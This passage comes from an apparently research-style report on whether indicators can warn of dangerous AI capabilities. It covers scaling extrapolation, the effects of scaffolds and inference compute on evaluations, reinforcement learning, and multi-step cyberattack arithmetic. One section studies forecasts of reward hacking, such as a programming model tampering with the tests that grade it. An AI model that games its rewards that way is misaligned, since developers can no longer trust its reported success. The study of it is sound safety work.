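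The search also takes relatively little compute. When developers increase the data in proportion to the model's size, compute grows with the square of the size, so a single run with a billion weights uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. A search over 256 combinations at the smallest size uses 1/256 as much compute as that one run.

### How small errors grow

Lourie and colleagues are much more cautious about extending the curve. Their test model had eight times as many weights as the largest model they used for fitting, so training it took about 64 times as much compute. The law still worked at that size. But when they fitted it several times, using different samples of 128 runs at each small size, the curves agreed near the data and diverged farther from it, and the estimates of ε varied greatly.

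An invented example shows why. Let x be a model's size as a multiple of 4 million weights, with the data growing in proportion, and compare two curves:

L = 1 + x^(−0.3)

L = 0.8 + 1.2x^(−0.235)

The fitted curves differ by at most 0.01 between 4 million and 34 million weights, so noisy measurements can't separate them. They differ by 0.04 at 268 million weights and by 0.14 at 100 billion. The small models' losses are still so far above the irreducible error, ε, that a slightly wrong exponent can compensate for a wrong value of ε. In a very large model, the loss is mostly ε, so the exponent can no longer compensate.

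Lourie and colleagues met this problem when they compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals at a manageable size. The field had taken nearly three years to settle which was better. In the small experiments, the design that developers now prefer was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested. When the curves were extended to larger models, the other design eventually overtook it if each design had its own ε, but the preferred design stayed ahead if both shared the same ε. The small experiments couldn't show which assumption was right, so they couldn't establish which design would be better for very large models.

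Numbers taken from toy indicators, such as an alarm threshold or Howe's multiplier, probably have the same weakness, and their error would grow with each extension.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Loss is predictable and task scores often aren't, so researchers have looked for a link between the two and found a fairly strong one. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have roughly equal abilities, even when they differ in size, hyperparameters and architecture. In their own comparison of transformer designs, scores on several tasks followed a common trend when plotted against loss.

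This holds even for abilities that appear abruptly or get worse with scale, because the curve can have any shape as long as all the models lie on it. But researchers can only draw the part of the curve that existing models have reached, so they can't use it to predict what a model with a lower loss than any before it will be able to do.

The link between loss and performance also breaks when the data changes. In the 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama seemed to give better performance for a given loss when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. A network that learns modular addition shares no training data with a language model, so their losses can't be meaningfully compared.

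### Fine-tuning as a preview

An ability is hardest to predict when no existing model shows it, because if every small model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning the small models on the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in scaling, than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, they beat chance even earlier.

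They described performance with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear. They then fitted a formula for how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

To predict when an ordinary model would gain the ability, they set D to the handful of examples in a prompt. They fitted everything to checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model, which scored at or near chance on all four test tasks. They then compared the predictions with the performance of 7- and 13-billion-weight models from the same family.

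Using all the 3-billion-weight checkpoints, Snell and colleagues predicted E to within 0.1 nats of its true value on all four tasks. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful prediction. On MMLU, they could predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 for CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

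These figures are somewhat generous because they count the earliest success for each task, and on GSM8K a narrow failure came between two successes. Snell and colleagues also compared different versions of their formula on the same four tasks. A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also be wide. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, they calculated that improving on the 70-billion-weight model by 0.15 nats would take about 325 billion weights. By the same reckoning, a prediction wrong by 0.1 nats could miss the right size by a factor of two or three.

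Snell and colleagues used LLaMA 2 to try to predict an ability closer to the frontier. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Fine-tuning shifted the point at which performance began to improve, as it had on the easier tasks, and they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to check this prediction.

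This method comes closest to an early warning of those that predict across model sizes, because it applies before any model has the ability. Its developers doubt that it will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills, since fine-tuning on one task may not improve all of those skills. The method also needs a few hundred worked examples of the task, which are easy to find for school mathematics but would be dangerous to collect for weapons development.

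### The distance to the frontier

To compare these results with the jump from a toy model to a frontier model, we need the training compute of the models involved. The smallest models in Lourie and colleagues' 2026 study had about 4 million weights, ten times as many as the network in Power and colleagues' division example, and trained on 32 tokens per weight. The formula 6pd, where p is the number of weights and d is the number of training tokens, gives about 3 × 10^15 operations for each of these models. Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so suppose one has 300 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 3 × 10^25 operations.

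| Prediction | Reach in training compute |
|---|---|
| When an ability will first appear, using fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times |
| Loss, from 34 million to 268 million weights | 64 times |
| Scores on tasks that small models can already partly do | 1,000 times |
| From a 4-million-weight model to the assumed frontier model | about 8 billion times |

The thousandfold figure comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which Snell and colleagues cite to show how far their own method falls short. Covering the last row would take more than 16 fourfold steps, each starting from a model that had confirmed the previous prediction. The conclusion would be much the same if the frontier model were ten times smaller than assumed here.

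Developers can extrapolate from toy models to frontier models in stages. A developer usually has last year's model, and the next one may need only a few times more compute, so an indicator that predicts across a fourfold increase in compute could be enough. But the prediction would then be based on evidence from last year's model, and the toy experiments would have done little more than suggest what to measure.

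### Forecasts of agent scores

Forecasters can also extend trends across finished frontier models, which already include the effects of post-training and tools. In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted how well AI agents (language models with scaffolding that lets them carry out tasks) would do on three benchmarks at the start of 2026. The forecasters used release dates to predict the best models' Elo ratings, which summarise how often people prefer a model's answers to another model's. They then converted the predicted ratings into benchmark scores.

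For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, the forecasters predicted 54% for agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. Some of them thought these numbers were too low because the method left out recent gains from extra inference compute. The best score at the end of 2025 was lower than predicted, at 80.9% according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

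That is a miss of about six percentage points, which is respectable. But it is hard to tell how much the statistical method contributed, because survey respondents did about as well. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* had asked participants to predict the best score on the same benchmark at the end of the year, and their median answer was 88%. Their median forecast for RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, was 1.1, very close to the result of 1.13. The scenario *AI 2027* was further off on software. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

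The errors went in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that scores on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity challenges, rose faster than the survey's combined forecast. Of these benchmarks, Cybench comes closest to measuring a dangerous capability, and underestimating such a capability is more dangerous than overestimating it. But one benchmark in one year doesn't establish a pattern.

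Scores from models released later in 2026 can't be used to test these forecasts properly, because the forecasts were for the start of the year. SWE-bench Verified scores also have little room left to improve, so extending almost any rising trend would now give a score near the top.

Apollo Research forecast two scores, one with little elicitation and one with the best available. They differed by 33 percentage points, more than five times the forecast's error. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would predict only the best score that any model will have reached by a certain date, but a developer halfway through a training run wants to know about that particular model.

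### Carrying an indicator across scale

Some regularities hold across model sizes, including models small enough to train in under an hour, so it is reasonable to look for similar regularities in indicators. For example, researchers could tune induction-head models at several sizes, check whether the ratio between when the alarm goes off and when induction appears changes smoothly, and then predict that ratio for a larger model before training it. They could also record the loss at which the alarm goes off, since loss is a better guide to ability than the number of training steps when the data stays the same.

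The scaling studies here predicted losses and scores, never a quantity inside the network, and a scaling law for loss does not show that an alarm threshold also follows a scaling law. Their tasks were harmless, and most were short questions with a known answer. The models had gone through all or part of pre-training and, at most, some fine-tuning on a single task. The scaling law in p and d has no term for the reinforcement learning that frontier developers now add.

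## How post-training, scaffolding and inference compute change capability

An indicator measured on a base model has one value for a given set of weights, but the model's score on a capability test also depends on what developers and users add afterwards, such as post-training, scaffolding and inference compute. If a change in these additions can push the score past a dangerous-capability threshold, no alarm level for the indicator can be right both before and after the change.

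How serious this is depends on how far S moves when only e changes.

### Larger token budgets

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured the effect of inference compute on up to 12 models across seven benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The main experiment tested six models, three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, on five benchmarks. The researchers added earlier data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one with 71 short hacking challenges and one with a single 32-step attack on a simulated network.

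Each model tried every task five times under each set of conditions. Most token budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. When a transcript grew too long, the model summarised the older parts. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that the answer had been saved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
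|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs done by typing commands | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

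Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. That partly explains the small gains on the two software benchmarks, where testers already allow long runs, but not the result on HealthBench, where 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The two large gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so better results on one problem with longer runs could add up to eight points to a model's score.

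The researchers also checked whether scores were still rising at the largest budget, which they defined as a final slope of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models met this threshold on TerminalBench, as did all ten on the hacking challenges and three of five on the network attack. The threshold is low, because a curve can meet it by gaining 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. On the hacking challenges, where each curve summarises 355 runs, two extra successes would be enough. "Still rising" therefore means only that the researchers had not found the model's limit, and any further gains could be small.

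Scores on a benchmark can also seem to have reached their limit under one testing method but not another. HealthBench scores hardly changed with longer runs. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget between ten separate attempts and counted a success if any attempt passed, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. It rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by less than three points on FrontierMath.

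These success rates overstate what someone could achieve without being able to recognise the right answer. The main experiment also counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to tell which. When runs without feedback were scored by only their first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when models learned whether they were right and nine when they didn't. An attacker breaking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, so these rates may be realistic for cyberattacks. They are less realistic for weapons development, where a mistake might not show up for weeks.

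An indicator's lead time no longer has a fixed end point. Howe could say exactly when a toy network had acquired induction, because the test was a single measurement with no token budget to set. A frontier model might fail a task with 64,000 tokens and pass it with 5 million, without any change to its weights. An alarm could therefore be early if the capability is tested at the smaller budget but late if it is tested at the larger one.

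### Newer models and fixed budgets

McFadyen and colleagues found that a fixed token budget can understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones, so a constant correction would not work. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off at smaller budgets, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark in the comparison, and on three of them, including the hacking challenges, the additional tasks were disproportionately hard. They also solved tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench. But they did not always need fewer tokens, so a small budget can hide their advantage.

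Someone who calibrated an indicator on scores from small inference budgets across several model generations would therefore underestimate how quickly capability had grown. They would set the alarm threshold too high for the newest model, so the error would be a missed warning, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

The pattern doesn't hold for every use of extra compute. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting a budget between ten attempts, and some did worse that way on FrontierMath. The comparison covered only six models from two companies. The researchers used one simple scaffold throughout and describe their results as a lower bound on what extra inference compute can achieve.

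### Different scaffolds, same weights

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the same five models on the same 139 questions with different scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The questions used were at two levels of difficulty, and each model had three attempts at each question. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. Another has the model act in turn as a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. The last has the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

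On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. If a safety framework had set a threshold at 70%, the same weights would have exceeded it only with the three roles.

The exact size of that gap is uncertain because a software fault stopped many of the Anthropic models' runs. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions.

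| Model | Failed runs counted as wrong | Runs hit by the fault removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Starace treats the right-hand column as corrected. But the fault occurred when a model tried to fetch a web page, so removing the affected runs may leave an easier mix of questions for the scaffolds that had the most faults. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

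ReAct also had slightly different tools from the other two scaffolds, which shared one set. Those two helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools may account for much of the gap. Whether the tools or the loop caused the gap matters for designing scaffolds but not for the argument about indicators, because a measurement of the weights can't detect a change to either.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the faulty runs removed, this was true of the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three. Apparently a strong model can do easy tasks with any reasonable scaffold, but it still depends on the set-up for tasks near the limit of its ability, which are the kind that dangerous-capability thresholds concern.

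### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers observe and what better elicitation would reveal. Because of this gap, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its own results as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of their models and did less for the rest. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports an earlier METR study's finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. On such tasks, the error from weak elicitation could be larger than the growth in capability that an indicator was supposed to predict.

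Small shortfalls in a test set-up can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor consider nine aspects of the set-up, such as tools and reasoning settings. If each were at 90% of its best and the losses multiplied, the test would show only 39% of what the model could do. They note that the losses aren't really independent, since extra compute can make up for a poor scaffold, so the 39% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

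An audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models found that only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A researcher validating an indicator against published scores would often not know which system produced a score.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, whereas scaffolding and inference compute arguably only reveal capabilities the weights already contain. In the most common form of reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, the model makes several attempts at a problem, software checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

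Researchers disagree about whether this creates abilities or sharpens existing ones. They often test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The improvement looks dramatic if each model gets one attempt, but the original model already had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but their base models matched or beat them with many.

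A plausible reason for this, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives in summarising the sceptics' case, is that a model that never produces a correct answer never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites further evidence on the same side. Base models already show habits such as checking their work and backtracking. In one study, starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning, which makes that part of the gain hard to describe as a new ability.

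Sun and colleagues designed an experiment to get round the missing reward. They adapted an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen, and wrote new puzzles for it. Their starting model, with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. They then trained it in three ways:

- When they rewarded only complete solutions, it learned nothing, because there were no successes to reward.
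- When they gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, the partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off. The model solved fewer than 0.01% of puzzles completely.
- When they began with partial credit and then switched to rewarding complete solutions, it solved fewer than 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

Any measurement of the starting weights would have given the same reading for all three runs. Only one run ended with the ability, and the researchers' reward design determined which one.

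The partial score would also have been a poor warning. It rose well before the sudden gain in the successful run, but it also rose in the run that had only partial credit and never made that gain. In grokking research, the second rise would count as a false alarm.

The starting model in this experiment may already have had some of the ability, since an average success rate of about 0.02% could still produce no successes in 12,800 attempts. It had also already been through post-training, so the result is little evidence of what its base model could do. Still, an ability that testers can't find in 12,800 attempts is absent for most practical purposes, and a developer who relied on those attempts would have been badly surprised. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can either create new abilities or strengthen existing ones, depending on the reward, the data and the difficulty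 of the task. The trained models handled harder and recombined versions of familiar problems fairly well, but did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning improves small skills the model already has until the model can chain them into solutions it never produced before. A model that becomes more reliable at each step can go from almost never completing a long task to completing it often. Researchers could call this sharpening, because every step was already there, or a new ability, because no realistic test would have found it. Safety thresholds depend on the whole task, so the ability is new for a developer's purposes.

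### Transitions in reinforcement learning

The long wait and sudden rise in Sun and colleagues' successful run resemble grokking, which is what they call it. They report the same pattern with other models and kinds of problem. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern when training mixes short and long tasks. It analyses a simplified case in which the model masters short tasks first. Until the model can reliably produce a correct chain of steps, its reward on longer tasks stays near zero, and the few rewards it gets come from lucky guesses, from which it learns nothing useful. The success rate then rises rapidly.

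During the flat stretch, practice on the short tasks keeps strengthening internal features that the longer tasks will need, even after the short tasks have reached full marks. If real models behave the same way, the reward curve would give no warning, but an internal measurement could. These features are therefore a promising place to look for an indicator, which would be measured during post-training on the weights being trained.

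### Forecasting reward hacking

Researchers have already built forecasts for this stage, mostly of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what the developer intended. For example, a programming model might tamper with the tests that grade its work. Reward hacking is a behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, but it can emerge abruptly during training, so it is a useful test of whether warnings are possible.

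Barez and colleagues describe a study by Abahana and colleagues (2026) that tracked models across checkpoints during training on rewards derived from human preferences. A classifier predicted later reward hacking from the reward model's uncertainty, the diversity of the outputs and how far the trained model had drifted from its starting point. Its ROC-AUC was 0.82, which means that it would score a randomly chosen case that led to hacking higher than one that didn't 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

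This signal is real, but a developer would find it hard to act on without other evidence. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of harmless cases catches about half of the harmful ones. If one case in ten leads to hacking, only 36% of alarms would be correct.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast hacking before training starts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, in 325 runs covering 33 training recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the model exploited the loophole in at least half of its attempts.

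Their results suggest that measuring the starting weights is not enough to predict the onset. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach it sooner. With the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate shifted the onset considerably.

They therefore built a simulator that takes the recipe into account. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that the model will solve it honestly, hack it or do something else. At each step it draws a set of imaginary attempts and updates the probabilities:

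next probabilities ∝ α × current probabilities + β

α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on what happened in the imaginary attempts, including those on other problems. The researchers estimated α and β from ten runs of the small model, then predicted the onset in the larger model under eight new recipes. The only information they took from the larger model was its behavior before training.

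The typical prediction was off by 11.3%, and the predicted order of the recipes correlated with the actual order at 0.85. For comparison, when the researchers estimated each recipe's onset from five real training runs and tested that against five others, the error was 23.5% and the correlation was 0.67. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the problems, and new training runs confirmed that hacking took almost twice as long to take over.

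This is some of the best evidence so far that a forecast can carry over from a smaller model to a larger one during post-training. The larger model was about seven times the size of the smaller one, and both came from the same family and faced the same problems. The researchers knew the loopholes and had a detector for them. In the published error, runs that never reached the onset count as if they had reached it at the last step, so the error doesn't show how often the simulator predicts hacking that never happens.

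A less demanding aim is to predict which kinds of hacking will appear. To estimate how often a model would use various exploits, the research group EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with text that made them more likely, then corrected for that effect. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a fixed alarm level would have failed. But the trend in the estimates perfectly separated the exploits that later emerged from those that didn't. The researchers caution that the task may have been unrealistic and that the method needs testing in actual reinforcement learning runs.

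*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) proposes an indicator that is closer to a precursor of reward hacking. It argues that before hacking becomes visible, the model learns both to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the imperfect reward will accept it. A model with both abilities can identify answers where correctness and reward differ. If this precursor proves necessary for hacking in general, researchers could look for it without knowing the loophole in advance, which they can't do with the simulator.

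All these forecasts need an agreed point at which hacking begins, and noisy training curves rarely provide one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a reward and defined onset as the earliest step at which the biased reward had diverged from a clean one and shortcuts had become common among high-scoring answers. It repeated the search with 12 pairs of thresholds fixed in advance and took the most frequent result. Onset varied substantially between biases, so a lead time measured on one kind of hacking may not apply to another.

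### What the weights allow

Measurements of a base model can still be useful. Elicitation can only use what the weights allow, and a pre-training indicator might track something that every later technique depends on. If so, the absence of a warning would be reassuring however much effort people later put into the model.

Some evidence supports this argument. On the simulated network attack, the oldest model that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving well before it used up its compute budget, apparently because it lacked the ability. Barez and colleagues describe a stronger case from the project that filtered information about biological hazards out of the training data. Even deliberate fine-tuning had difficulty bringing out the unwanted capability in the filtered models. By contrast, methods that try to remove knowledge after training may only suppress it.

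An indicator might also predict how models rank even if it can't predict their scores. Starace cites Ndzomga's (2026) comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made exact scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models fairly stable. A developer could use a stable ranking to decide which model to test first, but not to tell whether any model has crossed a threshold, because a threshold is an absolute level.

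The argument is weakest where something outside the weights can supply the ingredient. A model that never learned a fact can look it up if its scaffold includes a web browser. Reinforcement learning can also add an ingredient that pre-training left out, as it may have done in the puzzle experiment. People keep inventing scaffolds after a model is released, which is why some safety frameworks try to allow for later enhancements. Developers therefore can't rely on a single measurement of what the weights allow.

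To decide between the two views for a particular indicator, researchers could take base models, some with the indicator above its alarm level and some below, and put them all through the same range of post-training methods, scaffolds and token budgets. The models below the alarm level would be the most informative. If even one of them gained the ability after training with partial credit, or after receiving a browser, the ingredient would not be necessary. If none did, each would add only a little support for the indicator. Howe's 33 blocked runs without an alarm similarly could not rule out false alarms.

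This is practical at small scale. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 28 hours each. The comparison should include Snell and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes models on the task itself. That method uses some post-training to predict the effect of more, so an indicator based only on pre-training would have to predict more accurately to be worth using.

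## Dangerous capabilities as combinations of skills

Even when the training, scaffolding and token budget stay the same, a developer who wants warning of a cyberattack capability has to infer from a signal about one skill whether a model can combine many skills. This is difficult because the ability to combine them can appear suddenly even when each skill improves slowly.

### A chain of 32 steps

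Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the attacker needs all of them, and a model completes each one with probability p regardless of how the others went. In a single attempt,

chance of completing the attack = p^32

and in k independent attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p^32)^k

| Success rate per step | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
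| 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% |

The failure rate per step falls by half or a little more from each row to the next, as it might with steady progress. But the chance of completing the attack in one attempt rises from less than one in a thousand to about even within three rows. An attacker with one attempt needs a model that completes 97.9% of steps to have an even chance of success, but ten attempts lower that requirement to 91.9%.

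None of this requires an abrupt change inside the model. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a circular method of addition grew until it replaced the memorised answers, so there was a specific internal event to look for. The 32-step chain may involve no such event, in which case an indicator designed to detect one would miss the hazard.

Testing the steps separately would give much better warning. If the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, there is about a 70% chance that ten trials of the whole attack will all fail. A developer might then conclude that the model was far from success, although trials of individual steps would show that it was close.

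They would not show how close, though. If a model fails 3 of 100 trials at steps of equal difficulty, its true failure rate per step could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so its success rate on the whole attack could be anywhere from 6% to 82%.

### Where independence fails

Real steps vary in difficulty. A model that completes 31 of the steps 99.9% of the time and the last one 5% of the time averages 96.9% per step. If it completed all 32 steps at that average rate, it would have a 37% chance of completing the attack, but its actual chance is 4.8%. The average over component skills can therefore be high even when one weak skill makes the attack unlikely to succeed.

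Steps within one attempt can also succeed or fail together, in which case the simple calculation underestimates the attacker's chances. For example, a good choice of approach early on may make every later step easier. Suppose the model's success rate per step is 99% in half of its attempts and 81% in the other half. The average is still 90%, but the model completes the attack 36% of the time instead of 3.4%.

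Ten attempts by the same model aren't fully independent either, because if the model lacks a necessary skill altogether, all ten will fail. But an attacker may not have to start over each time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money.

Recovery from mistakes probably causes the largest departure from the simple calculation. If a model notices when a step has failed and retries it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 3.4% to 72%, even though its skill at each step is unchanged. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for cyber risk, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but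 fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair their own errors. Testing each step separately doesn't measure the skill of combining them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic underlies a long-running debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion weights answered 1% of the questions correctly, one with 13 billion answered 8%, and one with 175 billion answered 80%.

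Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the scoring. An addition answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If each sum has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently (a simplification, because of carrying), the three scores correspond to success rates of 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The per-digit rate therefore rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 13 between the last two, so the jump disappears. Part of the jump came from the spacing of the models, since the last one is more than 13 times the size of the one before. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with measures that credit nearly correct answers, several abrupt gains became gradual.

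Scoring does not explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous measures. Snell and colleagues' results on exam questions support the same conclusion. A developer therefore can't know in advance whether scoring will explain a jump on a test of a new hazard.

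For safety purposes, the label "artefact" is a little misleading. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in an attack has not taken over the network, so an all-or-nothing score is the right measure of the harm. The continuous score is better for forecasting. If it rises smoothly, the developer can get early warning by testing component skills and may not need to look inside the model. An internal indicator is more useful when even the continuous score stays flat.

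Krakauer and colleagues also mention a proposal that many supposedly emergent abilities come from a predictable improvement in in-context learning, together with post-training that makes larger models better at following instructions. If so, many abilities share in-context learning as a component, which induction heads support. But induction heads are still not a useful warning sign of dangerous capabilities, because they form so early in pre-training that nearly every language model would trigger the warning long before there was reason to worry.

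### Toy models with more than one skill

A few toy experiments have studied combinations directly, and they are closer to the real problem than grokking is. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size. They left some combinations, such as a small blue triangle, out of training and then asked the networks to generate them. To succeed, a network had to get all three attributes right at once.

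Performance on the missing combinations rose suddenly, which the researchers attributed to the success rates for individual attributes multiplying together. A network that gets each of three attributes right half the time gets all three right about one time in eight. At 90% for each, it gets all three right 73% of the time. The researchers also found that combinations involving concepts that were rare in the training data took considerably more training. The least practised attribute limited accuracy on the whole image, even when the network had long since learned the others.

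In Michaud and colleagues' account of smooth loss curves, each piece of knowledge improves some predictions on its own, whereas here the pieces give their full benefit only together. A developer who tracked each attribute separately would have anticipated the combined ability, but would have needed to know which three attributes to track.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues describe another way gradual learning can produce a sudden ability. They trained transformers on an artificial language with its own grammar and rules about which properties can go with which objects. Performance on narrower tasks, such as unscrambling a sentence, began to improve sharply once the transformers had learned the language's general structures.

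They compared this with percolation, the process by which scattered links join up into a connected whole. Imagine n objects and m properties, with a link between an object and a property whenever the network has learned that they go together. Let q be the share of all possible links that it has learned. Each object then leads to about qm properties, and each of those leads to about qn objects. If q²nm is less than 1, a chain of links soon dies out, and the network's knowledge consists of small islands. If it is more than 1, chains keep growing and most of the islands merge. The change comes at

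q = 1/√(nm)

With 100 objects and 10,000 properties there are a million possible links, but the separate clusters of linked objects and properties merge once the network has learned only about 1,000 links. Past that point, the network can work out combinations it never saw, because it can get from one object to another through the properties they share. Quadrupling the number of properties would double the number of links needed. Lubana and colleagues report that when they changed the structure of the data, the point at which their networks suddenly improved shifted as the percolation model predicts.

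Percolation is in one respect more encouraging for early warning than multiplication, because the islands of linked objects grow before they merge. In principle, a researcher could measure the islands' average size and see the change approaching, but this requires a map of the links. Researchers have such a map for an artificial language they designed, but nobody has one for the knowledge behind a cyberattack, where it isn't clear what would count as an object or a link.

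Both studies explain why combined abilities appear when they do, but unlike Howe's trial for induction, neither tested an early-warning indicator.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The 32-step chain has a real counterpart in The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen and colleagues used it in their work on inference compute. A model starts with access to the network and has to get from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The steps must be completed in order, so a model that gets stuck on one can't reach the later ones.

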